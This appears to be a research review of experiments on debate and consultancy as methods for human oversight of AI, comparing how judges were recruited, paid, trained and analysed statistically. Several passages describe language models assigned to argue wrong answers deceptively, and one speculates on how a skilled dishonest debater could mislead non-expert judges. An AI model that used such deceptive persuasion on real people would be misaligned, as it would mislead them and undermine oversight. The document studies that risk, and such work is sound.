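The New York University group tested debate with several rounds. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how the group, which included Bowman, Michael and Khan, tried to create a large gap in understanding between judges and debaters without hiding anything from the judges. Judges saw a short computer program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. The group compared debate with consultancy, using language models as the debaters and consultants.

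The judges were five people with no programming experience, hired through Pareto. They had all judged debates for Khan and colleagues, so they needed little new instruction. The group does not report what it paid them. Each judge could question the models and search the web. In each of two pilots, each judge did two debates and two consultancies.

| | Easier problems, GPT-4-Turbo | Harder problems, Claude 3 Opus |
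|---|---|---|
| Right after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Average searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

These figures do not show that consultancy is better than debate. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as 19 against 16 out of 20 would appear about a third of the time (own calculation). Each pilot also used only four questions.

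The dishonest consultants were unconvincing. The published confidence figures imply that five of the ten consultants in the first pilot defended the wrong answer, but only two of the ten in the second. None of these seven persuaded the judges, whose one mistake in consultancy was to disbelieve an honest consultant (own calculations). Human consultants had fooled Michael and colleagues' judges far more often.

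Judges often needed no knowledge of programming to spot the models' false arguments. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I", and the input was "Hello world", so the output was 0. The consultant defending the answer 1 told the judge that the program followed an abstract, metaphorical idea of how sentences begin. In the second pilot, a consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. A patient judge could also work through some of the easier programs by hand, and one reported doing so.

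Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates concerned the same program, which appears to convert a number from base 10 to another base. The number 8 is 22 in base 3, but a bug makes the program subtract 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3, so it outputs 222. A debater defending 22 could point to the correct conversion, and the judge had to notice what a single symbol did. The group needed more questions like this, with a false answer that is easy to defend and hard for an outsider to refute.

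The models were the main obstacle. GPT-4-Turbo argued vaguely even when the group pressed it for specifics. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy problems it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. Giving the dishonest side separate instructions also failed, because its style then made it identifiable. The group moved to harder problems, where Claude defended wrong answers more readily, but the honest side also made many mistakes on them. The group therefore abandoned the project in this form. The post-mortem does not treat the outcome as evidence against debate, because an experiment on resisting deception requires a model that can deceive competently.

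The judges also searched little and badly, a weakness that better debaters would not have fixed. Several times a judge typed in only the name of a variable, which is a label the programmer makes up, and so learned nothing about the programming language. A skilled dishonest debater could invent a false but consistent account of how the language works, and only an outside source would expose it. One reader of the post-mortem questioned the choice of judges and suggested that a good one would ask both models what to search for. Khan and colleagues had selected these people for reading arguments carefully, which is a different skill from looking things up in an unfamiliar field. A half-hour lesson on searching programming manuals might have helped, and the judges would still have been non-experts.

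In later experiments on code by Elasky and colleagues, the wrong answers were a model's own mistakes, so the setup didn't need a debater willing to lie. The judges were models, so the experiments don't show how well non-programmers would have done.

### A gain from debate among non-experts

Carro and colleagues had more success with non-experts. Their judges read debates about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Nothing was hidden from the judges, and each person judged only one debate, which had three turns of up to 100 words per side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

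Part of this encouraging rise comes from the low starting point. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy is slightly larger than its standard error, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing (own calculations). Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges who had read a debate did better on a related question about the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but the improvement was not significant.

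Carro and colleagues assigned their consultant each of the two answers in turn, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. If Claude had chosen its own answers and got most of them right, a judge who accepted them all could easily have scored above 57.6%.

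## How much of the difference between studies is due to the judges

The table lists who the judges were in the main studies, how the researchers prepared and paid them, and what came out.

| Study | Source of judges | Number kept | Screening | Training | Feedback | Pay and bonus | Expertise gap | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Mechanical Turk | 194 | Short reading test | Unknown | After each answer | 15¢ a task, 40¢ more if right | 90 seconds with the text | Arguments added nothing to quotations |
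| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Upwork | 16 | Application, then the best half of a pilot | Pilot | Unknown | Base unknown, bonuses and penalties up to 60¢ | Five minutes per judgment with the text | Arguments added nothing to quotations |
| Bowman and colleagues | Surge AI | 10, of whom 8 count in the averages | Unknown | Written advice | After each answer | At least $20 an hour, no bonus | Five minutes with the text, or missing knowledge | Assistant added 18 and 28 points |
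| Michael and colleagues | University debate team and researchers | 19 | Experience, no test | Pilots and group sessions | After each debate | Hourly, rate unknown, leaderboard | Hidden text | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Pareto | 21 | Referral, agreement, written explanations | 24 easy questions, calibration game | In training only | $35 an hour, no bonus reported | Hidden text | Debate 88%, consultancy 76–78% |
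| Rahman and colleagues | Prolific | 68 for consultancy, 51 for debate | Beliefs, then quality of written answers | Written guidelines | None described | About $16 an hour for the survey, judging unknown | Missing knowledge, hidden sources | Debate 70%, consultancy 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | Upwork | 106 | Trial task | Trial task | Unknown | $17.50 a question, $15 more if right for 39 people | Missing knowledge | Research questions did not help |
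| Liu and colleagues, detective stories | Prolific | 369 | Perfect approval rate, attention checks | One practice debate | After the practice debate | $4.50, 50¢ more if right | Hidden text | Rewriting one side moved verdicts by 8.6 points |
| Carro and colleagues | Prolific | 507 in five conditions | English as first language, 95% approval | Unknown | One debate each | Unknown | Missing knowledge | 41% before debate, 58% after |

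No single column in the table separates the studies where the method helped from those where it didn't. The method didn't help judges from Upwork in two experiments, one of which offered the largest accuracy bonus in the table. Debate helped judges from Prolific in two others. But the questions, debaters and comparison conditions also differed between experiments.

### Debate in 2022 and 2023

The sharpest contrast is between two New York University studies that used questions from the same set. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate in 2022, while Michael and colleagues found a benefit in 2023.

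Michael and colleagues give three explanations for the difference. First, their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always had to expect another challenge, while the 2022 writers faced at most one rebuttal. Second, their judges could question the debaters. Third, their judges could not see the story, while the 2022 judges could skim it and may have paid little attention to the arguments.

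Recruitment also changed, though none of these explanations concerns it. The earlier judges were crowdworkers who had passed a short reading test, while the later ones were competitive debaters and researchers who worked for months, were paid by the hour and discussed their mistakes in groups. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the two results how much any one change mattered. Michael and colleagues say their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

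The two studies also tested different things. The 2022 study measured whether arguments helped judges who already had the passage and the relevant quotations, while the 2023 study measured whether two opposed debaters helped more than one consultant. No one judged from quotations alone in 2023, and the 2022 study had no consultancies, so both results could be true of the same judges.

Some evidence for this comes from language models. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates without access to the story, showing it only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. If people respond the same way, a quotations-only condition in 2023 might have looked much like the one in 2022.

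The judges' starting accuracy also differed. Crowdworkers who saw only the passage scored between 62% and 70%, and adding both quotations and arguments raised this by one to five points. Judges in 2023 started close to 50% and reached 84%. Much of that gain must come from their starting with no knowledge of the story.

Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds, the fewest in which a debater can criticise the opponent and then answer the opponent's criticism. Debate still beat consultancy, and judges who could ask questions did no better than judges who only read. So debate can beat consultancy without open-ended length or questions from the judge. These results do not address the remaining explanation, hiding the text.

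Better judges would probably not have made the original design work, since the arguments also failed to help the 16 carefully selected judges in the second 2022 study. Carro and colleagues' participants needed only English as a first language and a good approval rating, yet debate improved their accuracy. Unusually able judges therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for debate to improve accuracy. But the studies used very different tasks, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the judges.

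Differences between debaters also complicate the comparison. The 2022 writers earned five times as much per vote for defending a wrong answer as for defending a right one, and the 2023 debaters competed on a leaderboard. Khan and colleagues had their trained judges read debates by two less persuasive models, and accuracy was significantly lower than with GPT-4-Turbo. The questions were different, but the judges came from the same small group, so results can change a lot without a change of judges.

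An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same transcripts to crowdworkers and competitive debaters, but it would have to be big. Suppose the gain in accuracy from using debate instead of consultancy is ten percentage points larger for debaters than for crowdworkers. With accuracies around 74% and 84%, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 500 verdicts in each of four groups, or roughly $11,000 at Khan and colleagues' cost per verdict (own calculations). For comparison, Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies.

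### Pay

The two studies with the highest accuracy after debate paid by the hour and reported no cash bonus for right answers. Both also gave their judges far more preparation than a crowdworker gets, so the high accuracy cannot be attributed to the hourly pay.

Experiments that changed only the pay mostly found small effects. Ho and colleagues' bonuses improved proofreading but not transcription, and extra pay made no difference to accuracy in *Bias in the Loop*. In the pilots for *ChatBench*, accuracy was higher with a bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. If the bonus did nothing and the comparisons were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time (own calculation), so the bonus may have had a small effect.

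Among the oversight studies, Recchia and colleagues came closest to such a test when they offered a $15 bonus. It made no visible difference to their control group, but they introduced new instructions at the same time.

Pay can only help where more effort would improve the judging. More effort apparently would not have helped Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers, but it may have helped Michael and colleagues' judges. About eight of their 24 mistakes in human debates came from stopping after one round or straight after a change of mind. If a larger reward for accuracy had prevented all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90% (own calculation). The actual gain would have been smaller, because some of those judges would still have been wrong after another round.

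Differences in pay could therefore plausibly change accuracy by a few points where judges control how long they work, but I don't expect them to make a failing method succeed.

### Feedback and calibration training

Parrish et al., Michael et al. and Bowman et al. all told judges the correct answer after every question. Khan et al. did so for only 24 training questions, and their judges were still right in 88% of the main test debates. Judges evidently don't need constant feedback to be highly accurate, at least if they have passed a selection stage.

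Feedback also did not eliminate overconfidence. Michael and colleagues' judges saw the correct answer after each verdict, yet they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. One reason may be that each judge made too few confident mistakes to notice a pattern. A judge who is right 88% of the time at that confidence level has a 28% chance of getting ten such verdicts in a row right (own calculation), and would then have good reason to think 95% was about right.

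Calibration training gives people many quick questions and compares their stated confidence with their results. Tetlock's brief training in probability gave forecasters lasting benefits. Khan and colleagues' judges all played a calibration game and were then underconfident in debates, but there was no untrained group to compare them with.

The way researchers ask about confidence also affects judges' scores. Rahman and colleagues' judges picked one of two answers and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some gave ratings below 40, which as probabilities would mean they thought the other answer more likely. They probably just meant they were unsure. The Brier score penalises such ratings heavily when the chosen answer is right. A rating of 30 then adds 0.49 to the total before averaging, while a rating of 50 adds 0.25.

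This may partly explain why the judges' Brier scores were about 0.27 before they had any help, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The difference between their scores after debate and after consultancy is still informative because both methods used the same scale, but the scores are a poor guide to how these judges compare with Khan and colleagues'.

Using confidence to filter verdicts raises a similar problem. Verdicts with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time in Khan and colleagues' static debates, while those rated 75 or higher by Carro and colleagues' participants were right 74% of the time. Training may account for some of this gap, but the questions were different, and Carro and colleagues' participants rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" instead of giving a probability.

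### Practice

Practice raised accuracy by about four points among Parrish and colleagues' regular workers, mostly after their first 20 tasks, and by less than one point among Bowman and colleagues' participants. It raised accuracy by almost 19 points among the annotators who searched QuALITY passages under a time limit. Practice therefore seems to help people search a text more than it helps them weigh arguments about it.

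The amount of practice is also hard to compare. An average crowdworker in 2022 did about 69 tasks at a minute each, or little more than an hour of judging. Michael and colleagues' participants each judged about 22 much longer sessions and also learned from arguing. Khan and colleagues' annotators worked more than 33 hours each on average (own calculations).

Carro and colleagues' participants became more accurate after a single debate each, so judges don't need long practice to benefit from debate. Practice may still explain a few percentage points of the difference in final accuracy between these participants and the Pareto judges, but harder questions could explain many more.

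### Selection

How much a screening test can raise accuracy depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the test measures the difference. If a team keeps the better half of its candidates, the average gain is about

0.8 × *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracy and *e* is the standard deviation that luck adds to their test scores. The 0.8 is how far the average of the top half of a normal distribution lies above the overall average, in standard deviations.

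Michael and colleagues' statistical model implies that the standard deviation of judges' true accuracy, *s*, was about 5.5 points in human debates. On a 24-question test with 84% accuracy, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. Keeping the half of candidates who scored higher on such a test would raise average accuracy by 2.6 points. If *s* were twice as large, as it might be in a mixed crowd on an online platform, the gain would be about 7 points. Khan and colleagues dropped only nine of 30 people, which by the same reasoning would have added between 1.5 and 4.5 points (own calculations), or less if agreement is a worse guide to skill than accuracy.

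A screening test raises judges' accuracy in every condition, so when the same people judge both debates and consultancies, the difference in accuracy between the two may hardly change. The difference can grow if the test removes careless people, who gain little from any method.

Selecting judges distorts a comparison more when it affects only one side. Rahman and colleagues chose their debate judges from people who had already done consultancies. Bowman and colleagues removed two high scorers based on the same answers that made up the unaided baseline. In both cases the distortion is likely smaller than the reported benefit, but it accounts for part of that benefit.

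### Many verdicts from few people

Figures from studies with few judges are also a less reliable guide to how new judges would perform. Suppose two of 19 judges are unusually good and each judges eight debates. All 16 of their verdicts will tend to be right, but another group of 19 might include nobody like them. The verdicts therefore provide less information than the same number from separate people.

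Statisticians measure this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of verdicts per judge and *r* is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. The formula gives the factor by which the variance of the average grows, so the standard error grows by its square root.

If the 19 judges in Michael and colleagues' study had split its 154 human debates equally, each would have judged 8.1. With an illustrative *r* of 0.1, the design effect is then 1.71. This raises the standard error of the 84% accuracy from 3.0 to 3.9 points and makes the 154 verdicts equivalent to about 90 independent ones. The table applies the same *r* to other studies (own calculations, assuming equal workloads).

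| Study | Verdicts after debate | Judges | Verdicts per judge | Standard error if independent | Standard error with *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, full version | about 4,400 | 194 | 23 | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Michael and colleagues | 154 | 19 | 8 | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Khan and colleagues | about 480 | 21 | 23 | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 51 | 9 | 2.2 points | 2.9 points |
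| Carro and colleagues | 92 | 92 | 1 | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |

Each additional verdict from the same judge adds less information than the one before. With *r* at 0.1, 21 judges cannot supply more information than 210 independent verdicts, however many debates they judge. Unequal workloads also raise the standard error. Two of Michael and colleagues' judges handled 36 of the debates, and if the others shared the rest equally, the standard error would be 4.0 points instead of 3.9.

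The true *r* may be lower. Michael and colleagues' model implies an *r* between 0.02 and 0.03 for human debate, which would make the standard error 3.2 points. For human consultancy it implies about 0.09, because judges differed more in how well they handled a lone adviser (own calculations). Both values are rough because there were so few judges.

Differences between judges distort a comparison of two methods less when the same judges use both. If one judge is ten points better than average at everything, those ten points raise both figures and cancel out of the difference. Khan and colleagues used this design, rotating every judge through debate and consultancy and balancing the assignment of questions to methods. The design does not cancel out a judge's particular talent for one method.

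Some of the judges in Michael and colleagues' study judged both debates and consultancies, but they did not divide their work evenly between the two. If 19 people had judged the debates and a different 19 the consultancies, an *r* of 0.1 would have raised the standard error on the ten-point difference from 5.4 to about 6.6 points (own calculation). The actual standard error is lower because of the overlap, but how much lower depends on who judged what.

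Studies with one verdict per person avoid the problem but need many people. Carro and colleagues' results show how much groups of about a hundred people can vary. Three groups recruited under the same rules read debates and gave verdicts before any further step. The group that only read a debate went from 41.3% to 57.6%, the group that would later discuss the question with other people from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the group that would later discuss it with two language models from 50.5% to 54.3%.

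The gains were therefore 16, 11 and 4 points. Expecting a discussion may have changed how carefully people read, but chance could also explain the differences. If a third of the judges in each group switched between a right and a wrong answer, the standard error of the difference between the largest and smallest gains would be about eight points (own calculation). Two studies of this size could report gains of 16 and 4 points even if their judges had the same ability, training and pay.
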